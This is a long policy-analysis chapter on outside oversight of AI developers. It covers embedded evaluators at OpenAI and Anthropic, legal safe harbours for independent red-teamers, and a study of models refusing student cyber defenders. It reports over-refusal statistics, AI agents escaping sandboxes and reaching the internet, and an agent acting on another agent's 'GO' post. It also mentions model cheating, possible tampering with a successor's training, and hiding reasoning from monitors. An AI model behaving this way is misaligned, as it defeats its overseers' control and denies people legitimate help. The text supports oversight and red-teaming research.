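One argument for placing outside assessors inside AI companies is that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. The July break-in supports this argument, because OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. But some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR had found an unusual amount of cheating when it tested that model in June. Testing a finished model can therefore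 give some warning of how it will behave, though METR's test could not have revealed the agents' route to the internet.

Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, and this is the best supported of the premises. No test of a model would have shown that OpenAI's on-call staff had no rule for stopping a suspicious run, or that news of the agents' message board had not reached the right leaders. An embedded assessor could have noticed both, but only with access to the incident records and the people who wrote them. An assessor at OpenAI or Anthropic would have had less chance of preventing the incidents at AISI and Irregular, because those outside organisations ran the tests.

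The remaining premise concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, which mentioned being tested in 2 per cent of cases early in one stage of training and in more than 20 per cent later. A model may also learn during training to describe a bad plan in innocent terms, so the finished version can look safer than an earlier one. Assessors who see several checkpoints can spot such a change. However, a developer can easily supply checkpoints remotely, so this premise supports deeper access more than it supports having assessors work on site.

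The main argument for having assessors work on site is security. A remote tester needs credentials that work over the internet, and a thief who stole them might be able to copy the model or remove its safeguards. On site, the developer can provide the laptops, log what assessors do and check what they take away. European Central Bank inspectors already work this way, in locked offices with read-only access to a bank's systems. Embedding could therefore give testers deeper access and the developer tighter security. Even a small team may be useful. In METR's earlier stress tests of internal monitoring, one employee working at Anthropic for three weeks found several previously unknown weaknesses.

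Some tests may not need anyone on site. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes "double-blind" evaluations inside a secure enclave, which even the computer's owner cannot read. The developer and the tester agree in advance on the code the enclave will run, so neither has to show the other its secrets. This suits a fixed set of questions for a fixed model, but it would not help someone find out how a company handles its alerts.

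### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to give outside evaluators access that Nolan (2026) describes as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The evaluators would get desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" the same day.

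Neither promise settled what evaluators could publish or who would choose them. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its five conditions are independent evaluators, several organisations with differing expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees. Retaliation could mean a lawsuit, or a loss of funding after an unflattering report.

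The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments companies signed on 29 September, is less demanding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises the relevant part as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without giving outsiders the same access as its employees. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

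### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models, and Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

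| Assessor | Question | What OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its own tests and monitors missed? | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
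| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Model internals, which Goodfire will analyse with its own software |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety case documents |

Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December, and both sides intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run. It has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors again.

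Goodfire's role is different because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check in the same sense as the other three.

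The four assessments leave a gap in the testing of security controls. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessors cover at least a company's monitoring of its own AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of its models. OpenAI's assessors will examine alignment and monitoring, but none of their main questions is whether the sandboxes can contain the agents. The July break-in began with a weak sandbox, and another model escaped in September. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment that has tested such controls, and they expect developers to be reluctant because the details would help an attacker.

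Fixed periods may also prove too short. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the July break-in but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits after early drafts of the report exposed questions and limitations. Even then, they could not query the model involved. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

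### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. These terms are a clear improvement on METR's June agreement, which gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

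Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request cuts to intellectual property and "other non-public information". That phrase could cover almost everything an embedded assessor learns. Transluce can say publicly if the cuts meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete findings.

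Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the reason for embedding assessors. If Transluce found that an unreleased research model behaved like the one in July, the committee would learn of it but the public would not.

The most unusual rules cover what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

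Suppose an employee tells Apollo that alerts raised at night usually wait until morning. If the alert records are within the agreed scope, Apollo can check them and might find that ten night-time alerts waited seven hours on average. It can publish that finding, though OpenAI might ask it to remove the figures as confidential. If the records are outside the scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the employee's account. If OpenAI declines, readers learn that something is missing but may not learn that it concerns night-time alerts.

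The rule is reasonable in that employees can be wrong, and a careful assessor would look for a second source anyway. But when an assessor asks for confirmation, managers learn that somebody has raised the subject, and in a small team they may be able to guess who. The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers accused of sharing confidential information with METR gives the remaining staff another reason to be careful. Whatever the merits of that accusation, employees need to know in advance what they may tell an assessor. OpenAI could give them a written list of permitted subjects and promise not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

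### Whether the terms match the pledge

Transluce states plainly that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. The differences are clearest next to the conditions in the open letter.

| Subject | The open letter's condition | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The same as senior employees doing similar risk assessments | An agreed selection; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Staff | Candid one-on-one conversations with relevant employees | For Apollo, a list of approved employees; OpenAI must hear first about substantive talks with others |
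| Cuts to reports | Time-limited, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | For Apollo, confidential information; for Transluce, any non-public information |
| The board | Prompt, unfiltered communication | Transluce can go directly to the board's safety committee |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |

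The terms match the letter most closely on money and contact with the board, but fall furthest short on access to records and staff, which is what "employee-like access" would ordinarily mean.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made this criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By Von Arx's reading, only two of the four assessors can talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx says employees matter because they "tell you what you're missing". Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose credible assessors without being forced to, but says the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

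OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord. That may be true, since the Accord commits it to much less than Altman promised, but it does not address the critics' objections.

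The assessors did not have access to Slack. With it, an assessor might have learned in May that one OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet. But internal messages also contain personal matters and business plans unrelated to safety, and Charnock and colleagues warn that employees who know an assessor is reading may censor themselves or move to a private channel. OpenAI could start by sharing the channels its staff use for handling alerts and incidents, which have high safety value and less private material.

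Developers also have a legal reason for caution. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that a security consultant had written for it about a data breach. An assessor's notes could likewise be used as evidence. This must concern OpenAI, because California sued it over the July break-in on the day OpenAI announced its assessors. Charnock and colleagues accept that voluntary assessments can expose a well-meaning company to risks that its less open rivals avoid. They suggest agreeing before the work starts on how to handle a court's demand, but think developers will mostly have to accept the risk. Requiring assessments of every large developer would remove the disadvantage of going first.

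### Anthropic's evaluators

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face has been the victim of an escaped agent and would bring first-hand knowledge of what one can do, but it also hosts and distributes models that compete with Anthropic's.

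Anthropic discovered the January break-in while gathering records for METR's separate inquiry into the company's incidents that summer. An outside request can therefore expose a gap before the outsider has analysed anything, because the company has to check whether its records are complete.

METR has also published criticism of Anthropic. In October it reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risks from its models, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But it reached that view mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not examine those examples, so they had to trust METR's judgement instead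 of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is independent and competent.

Accenture is a more doubtful choice on the first count. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. The investment could relieve a shortage of evaluators. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a harsh report could damage a valuable relationship with a leading supplier. The open letter, published the same day, says evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

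Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that the promised access produces useful results. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the distinction between access and evidence matters. METR had good access to the model but still lacked a test that could reliably measure its ability.

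Apollo's answer is to start from claims that a developer must be able to defend. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four, all about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
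- No model attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

This gives assessors something definite to disprove. A single training task that rewarded a model for disabling a monitor would refute the claim about training, and assessors need access to the training environments to find one. Confirming the claims is much harder. Suppose Apollo reads 3,000 randomly chosen sessions from OpenAI's internal use and finds no subversion. If one session in 1,000 contained an attempt, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that a sample this size would include none (0.999^3,000). Apollo could be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, but if OpenAI's staff ran a million sessions, there could still be nearly 1,000 attempts.

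Even this assumes that Apollo recognises every attempt it reads. If models can hide their reasoning, finding no attempts in the sample is much weaker evidence, so the claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection. Apollo could measure detection by planting known examples among the sessions and counting how many its reviewers and OpenAI's monitors find. Apollo would also need to choose the sample itself, because if OpenAI chose the 3,000 sessions, the calculation would not apply to the rest.

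Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. The Belfer Center's study of earlier findings suggests that this last problem is a serious risk. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make a senior employee responsible for responding, and to publish which recommendations it will adopt and how. They want assessors to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and take serious unresolved concerns to the board. Eventually, they would also have assessors go to a government body when the company's own procedures fail.

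### Keeping assessors independent

An assessor who spends years inside a company may come to share its assumptions. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless favour continuous assessment, because AI companies change their systems too quickly for occasional visits to be enough. To preserve independence, they suggest that the assessor's colleagues outside the company periodically review the findings. They also discuss a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. In US banking, some senior examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised, which reduces the temptation to please a future employer. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and waiting periods.

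Money is the harder problem. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment protects METR from one kind of pressure, but somebody else then has to pay its staff. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and co-authors on how few organisations are qualified to do this work. Brundage runs an AI verification institute and signed the open letter. If every large developer wanted a permanent team, the few qualified groups would have to take staff off research and pre-release tests, or leave the work to firms with closer commercial ties to the industry.

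Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their size, and a body they did not control could choose and pay the assessors. This would stop a company from cutting off an assessor's income after an unfavourable report, as the open letter's signatories want. The company would still control the building, the laptops and the list of employees an assessor may talk to, so assessors would also need a right of access that the company could not withdraw at will.

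## Independent researchers and the campaign for a safe harbour

The assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic had to negotiate which records they could read and which staff they could question. Many academics, journalists, artists and hobbyists test AI systems without any agreement with the developer. They open an ordinary account and try to make the model misbehave, which usually breaks the terms of service they accepted. The developer can then close the account and could in some cases sue.

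A safe harbour is a promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. The best-known proposal for AI is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Its 23 authors have experience of testing AI systems, so they know the problem first-hand and would also benefit from a safe harbour.

### Testing under threat of suspension

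The artist Reid Southen reported that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. In its terms of December 2023, Midjourney warned anyone whose deliberate infringement cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

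Longpre and colleagues also know of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but withhold most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous. They say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Researchers therefore can't tell what will get them banned, and a ban would stop all their other work on the same model. Some wait for someone else to try a method first. Others may choose milder tests, such as attacks that produce text instead of images, or share their findings only with close contacts.

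The evidence for these effects is thin. It comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do this research anyway. The discussions left out anyone the rules had deterred completely, so they could understate the problem as easily as overstate it.

Many researchers avoid the risk by testing a model such as Meta's Llama, whose weights they can download. Someone who attacks a copy on their own computer has no account to lose. But researchers may learn little from this about the filters and monitoring around a closed product that millions of people use.

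### What software security researchers have

People who look for flaws in ordinary software have also faced lawsuits and threats. After years of campaigning, they have several protections, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains where these fail to cover AI research. Researchers worry mostly about two American laws. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation.

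| Risk | Researcher looking for software security flaws | Researcher testing an AI model for bias or harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1201 | An exemption covers good-faith security research | No exemption |
| Prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Since 2022, federal policy has been not to charge good-faith security research | The policy may not apply |
| A lawsuit by the company | Many companies promise not to sue people who follow their disclosure rules | Most such promises leave out flaws unrelated to security |
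| Loss of access | Can often test a copy they own | Usually needs an account with the developer |

The Justice Department's charging policy covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher who showed that a chatbot gave women worse medical advice than men would have found a serious fault, but perhaps not a security flaw. The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so a company could still sue the researcher.

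### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues begin with past testing by outsiders. After companies released their models, outside testers found that requests in less common languages could get past GPT-4's safeguards, and that customers could remove safety training by fine-tuning a model through the developer's own service. The value of this work is hard to dispute, although people did all of it without a safe harbour.

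The paper then argues that invited testers can't replace uninvited ones. Companies choose whom to invite, and some never tell unsuccessful applicants the outcome. The authors also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's programmes. That impression is weak evidence of favouritism, but companies that choose their own testers have a conflict of interest even if they never act on it.

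The paper's remaining premise is that company rules deter good research and existing safe harbours don't fix this. The evidence here is firmer and comes from a comparison of seven developers' published policies in early 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours, but these mainly covered conventional security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide alone who had acted in good faith. Google, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere had no safe harbour, though Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its model if the tester reported any harmful output.

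Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained in detail how they enforced their rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users much explanation for a block, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney offered an appeal. Under the policies of Anthropic, Meta and Cohere, a researcher could therefore lose access without learning why or being able to appeal.

The proposed remedy has a legal and a technical part. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If somebody else sued, the company would say that the researcher had acted in good faith. The company could not prevent a prosecution, and in some places generating certain images is a crime for any reason.

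The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, because a company can cut off a researcher's access without suing. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, offer an appeal, and restore any account it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to block research merely because the results might hurt its interests. Neither the legal nor the technical safe harbour would help a tester whose requests the model refuses.

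In return, researchers would have to limit their tests to systems within the agreed scope, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who came across other people's private data would have to stop, report it, and delete every copy.

### Whether it would shield malicious users

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain protection just by calling themselves researchers, because protection would depend on what people did. Someone who used a jailbreak to run a phishing campaign would have broken the rules, and the company could respond as it does now.

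That reply works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a court can look back over months of conduct, but a company has to decide about a suspicious account while somebody is using it. The paper therefore suggests that researchers register in advance, giving their institution, their timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to test. When a filter flags an account, the company could check it against the register. Researchers who still lost access could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide in about 30 days.

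Suppose a company's filters flag 2,000 accounts in a month and 25 of them belong to registered researchers. The company can suspend the other 1,975 immediately. At half an hour each, checking the 25 would take staff about twelve hours, which is little time for a large developer.

Registration would probably not have helped Southen, however, who is the paper's main example of unfair treatment. One of the paper's own suggested criteria is whether the account holder belongs to a recognised academic or research institution, and a company could suspend anyone who had not registered. An appeal open to everyone would close this gap, but the company would then have to review many more cases, including some from people who are lying.

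Longpre and colleagues also suggest letting universities and non-profits decide who gets access. Each institution would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. This would reduce the developer's work and its control over who studies its products, provided the developer did not exclude institutions that criticise it.

These safeguards are weakest for the most dangerous information. If a registered researcher extracts workable instructions for making a pathogen, suspending the account afterwards doesn't get the instructions back. A developer could reasonably exclude a short list of such topics from a general safe harbour and let only people it has vetted test them. The authors believe that the benefits of wider testing would outweigh the added risk of misuse, but they accept that others may disagree and that the question needs more evidence.

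### The Copyright Office's refusal

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one to let researchers study bias in generative AI. A group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, asked for a wider exemption that would cover other harmful outputs.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended against it, and the Librarian followed the advice that October. The Office accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But it found that companies' control over their own services was holding researchers back, and that section 1201 probably didn't cover what they were doing:

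- Researchers who open a new account after a ban still log in with valid details, so they have not broken through a lock.
- Spacing out requests to stay under a rate limit is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it.
- The system processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt, so the prompt doesn't disable the safeguard.

The Office also found no example of anyone dropping a project because of section 1201. To show that the law was not the obstacle, it quoted Longpre and colleagues' own statement that a legal safe harbour would not prevent account suspensions. It added that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that similar work outside it was illegal.

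The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that comments on these petitions, supported an exemption. It agreed with most of the Office's legal analysis but thought using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as circumvention.

Although the exemption was denied, the ruling helped researchers, because someone whom a company threatens under section 1201 for using a jailbreak can now cite the Office's view. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's post, co-written by Harley Geiger, who had testified for the exemption, calls this good news but notes that it is not a safe harbour. A court could disagree with the Office, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act still applies. Breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security is probably still illegal.

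The U.S. Copyright Office has begun a new round of exemption requests, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). It intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices. Renewal would keep the exemption for security research in force until October 2030. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to file their first evidence. To succeed where the 2024 petition failed, a request on behalf of AI researchers would probably need to show that somebody had abandoned a project for fear of section 1201, and the Office's own assurances may have made such cases harder to find.

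### Bounties and a standard promise

After reading a draft of the safe harbour paper in January 2024, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the authors thought the wording still left some doubt about what it covered.

Companies have also begun to pay for jailbreaks through bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic has run invitation-only bounties for jailbreaks since 2024. These programmes give some outsiders permission to attack a model on topics that a general safe harbour might exclude, but the company chooses the questions and the participants.

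Competitions are another authorised route. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, worked with the security company Gray Swan on a large contest to attack AI agents, which it describes in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), it gives companies and researchers a shared standard for authorising AI tests. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* reports that it builds on a safe harbour for ordinary security research, which HackerOne introduced in 2022 and many organisations adopted. Companies can use the ready-made text instead of writing their own, and researchers have only one set of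 terms to learn. The safe harbour protects researchers only if the company that owns the system has adopted it.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to report than a bug

A software bug is normally in a particular piece of code. The finder reports it, the maintainer repairs it, and both can check that the attack no longer works. A jailbreak exploits something a model has learned, so there may be no single line to repair, and a slightly different prompt may still work after a fix. Anthropic had this problem with the universal jailbreak that government testers found, and restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

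Chance makes repairs harder to check. Suppose a jailbreak works on 12 attempts in 100. The developer announces a repair, and the researcher who found the jailbreak tries it 20 more times without success. Even if the repair did nothing, that would happen about 8 per cent of the time (0.88^20). Fifty failures in a row would be much better evidence, since they would happen only about 0.2 per cent of the time if the repair did nothing.

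But a researcher who makes 50 attempts to get forbidden material can easily lose their account. Deng and colleagues, whose *MasterKey* study the U.S. Copyright Office examined, left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of their main tests partly because its owner, Baidu, suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks. A disclosure policy for AI therefore needs to let researchers keep testing after they report a flaw.

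People may also disagree about whether there is a flaw to report. In one small test in the Copyright Office's record, filters blocked 97 to 99 per cent of harmful requests and 2 to 5 per cent of helpful ones. A single harmful answer from such a system may be one of the few that its designers expected the filters to miss. A useful report has to give both the prompt and the number of attempts, so that the developer can tell a new weakness from ordinary error.

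Publishing a finding is also awkward because the prompt is the attack. It may work on several companies' models, so the finder may have to warn all of those companies before telling the public. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers differed widely on whether to notify companies in advance and whether to publish their prompts. In 2025, the AI Security Institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far software disclosure practices could apply to what they call safeguard bypasses, and supported public programmes for reporting them.

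### NIST's unpublished exercise

Outsiders don't need a safe harbour if the owner of a system invites them to attack it. In October 2024, about 40 people spent two days attacking AI systems by invitation at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that they found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs public tests, organised the event as part of ARIA, a NIST programme for assessing the risks of AI.

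*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers found their red team. They first held an online contest open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. The contestants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. These tasks were mostly harmless, so the organisers could admit almost anyone and see who did well.

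The red teamers at the conference came from the 30 highest scorers and were divided into two teams. (The Decoder's figure of about 40 may include other participants.) Four companies had applied to have their systems attacked, including a text-to-video generator and a tool that answered questions about documents. The teams tried to produce six kinds of harm from a standard list of AI risks. They also had to judge how useful the list's categories were, because one aim was to assess NIST's own guidance on generative AI.

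The 139 findings average three or four per person, a good result for two days' work. The total doesn't show how serious the problems were or how many attempts failed, so nobody can use it to estimate how often the systems would misbehave in ordinary use.

NIST did not release the results. The Decoder attributes this to political pressure. In August 2025, Wired reported an unofficial explanation from people familiar with the work, who said it was one of several NIST documents held back for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. The Decoder also reports that new federal guidelines call for the same kind of testing.

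In November 2025, NIST (2025) published a report on the wider ARIA pilot. It concluded that model testing, red teaming and trials with ordinary users could together give a fuller picture of an AI system. A general report is useful to people who design tests, but other developers would probably have learned more from the individual attacks.

The organisers had obtained permission for the test, and no security rule stopped it, but they lost much of its public value afterwards. Before the test began, the agreement with the four companies could have set a publication date and allowed cuts only to withhold details of flaws that still needed repair. A government could break such an agreement, but it would have to do so openly.

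### What public testing can add

Humane Intelligence ran another exercise in late 2024 with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Participants from nine countries, some in person and some online, looked for bias in nine languages. Kennedy and colleagues say the results helped to build new benchmarks. A developer's staff might well miss an insult or stereotype that a native speaker would recognise.

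The paper concludes from the three events that a government can recruit a more varied red team than a company can, and that the volunteers' knowledge of local customs makes the tests more realistic. It also predicts that public exercises will help small companies that can't afford a red team. The claim about variety is plausible, but several of the authors helped to run the events, and the paper gives few results and doesn't compare the volunteers with an in-house team. Organisers could make that comparison by giving both groups the same product for the same two days and counting the serious flaws that only one group found.

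Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, are more doubtful about who benefits. Drawing on 26 interviews and observations of three public events, they ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". Volunteers can give a company days of skilled work and have no say over what it does with the findings. The 457 contestants in the NIST pilot, for example, attacked systems that others had chosen and built. They could show that a meal planner gave dangerous advice, but nobody had asked them whether the planner should exist or what it should refuse to discuss. Singh and colleagues want the public to take part in those earlier decisions too.

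## When a model's own safeguards refuse the people testing it

A safe harbour would protect a researcher's account, but the model could still refuse to answer. AI companies withhold harmful help in two main ways, and both can block someone with a good reason to ask. Refusal training teaches the model to decline such requests. A filter is a separate program that screens requests and answers, and it can stop a conversation the model would have continued.

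The problem is especially bad in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders do much the same work. The surest way for an engineer to check a repair to a company's login page is to write an attack on the original flaw and run it against the repaired page. A thief looking for an unrepaired copy of the page would ask a model for the same attack in the same words. The model cannot tell the two requests apart because the code doesn't show who owns the page or who gave permission.

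Refusals also spoil tests of what a model can do. AISI partly avoids this by testing with some filters switched off, but most testers have access only to the public product.

### Scale's study of student defenders

Many safety tests count every refusal as a success. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines refusals of people who should have got help. The researchers, who work for the AI data company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt therefore came from a defender. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024.

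A program searched the models' answers for phrases such as "I can't help" and counted any match as a refusal. Other searches picked out prompts with at least one of 11 attack-related terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", and prompts with signs of authorisation, such as "blue team" or "our network".

| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With an attack-related term | 30.5% |
| Without one | 11.2% |
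| With a sign of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| With both a term and a sign of authorisation | 50.0% |

The models were 2.72 times more likely to refuse when a prompt contained an attack-related term. Claude refused most often (19.5 per cent) and Llama least (6.6 per cent). The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests for help making a system harder to attack and 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malware, but none about analysing logs.

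Surprisingly, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent when the researchers rewrote the prompts to remove signs of authorisation. They suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to distrust such claims because people who write jailbreaks often pretend to be security researchers. Some distrust is sensible. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents went ahead because it took another agent's post, "GO", for authorisation.

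The percentages imply that only about 118 of the 2,390 prompts contained a listed term, and that the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals, nearly nine in ten of the total, were for prompts with none of the terms. Attack vocabulary therefore makes a refusal more likely but accounts for few refusals. This agrees with the paper's finding that the listed terms and signs of authorisation predicted refusals barely better than guessing, while a measure of the whole prompt's meaning predicted them fairly well. The 50 per cent figure seems to be based on about ten prompts.

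The counting program also overcounted refusals. In a sample of 200 answers, it found 100 where human reviewers found 70. Its list of refusal phrases included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might contain. The program may have overcounted most on prompts about attacks, which would inflate the 2.72.

Campbell and colleagues had no prompts from attackers, so they cannot say whether the models refused attackers more often than defenders. Safeguards that refuse 12 per cent of defenders are useful if they also refuse 95 per cent of attackers, but not if they refuse only 12 per cent of them. The researchers also studied only single prompts, so they don't know how often a student got help by asking again. They worry that an AI agent defending a network could not rephrase a refused request and might fail without anyone noticing. That is plausible,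 but they did not test any agents, and newer models may behave differently.

### Models that would not help with safety research

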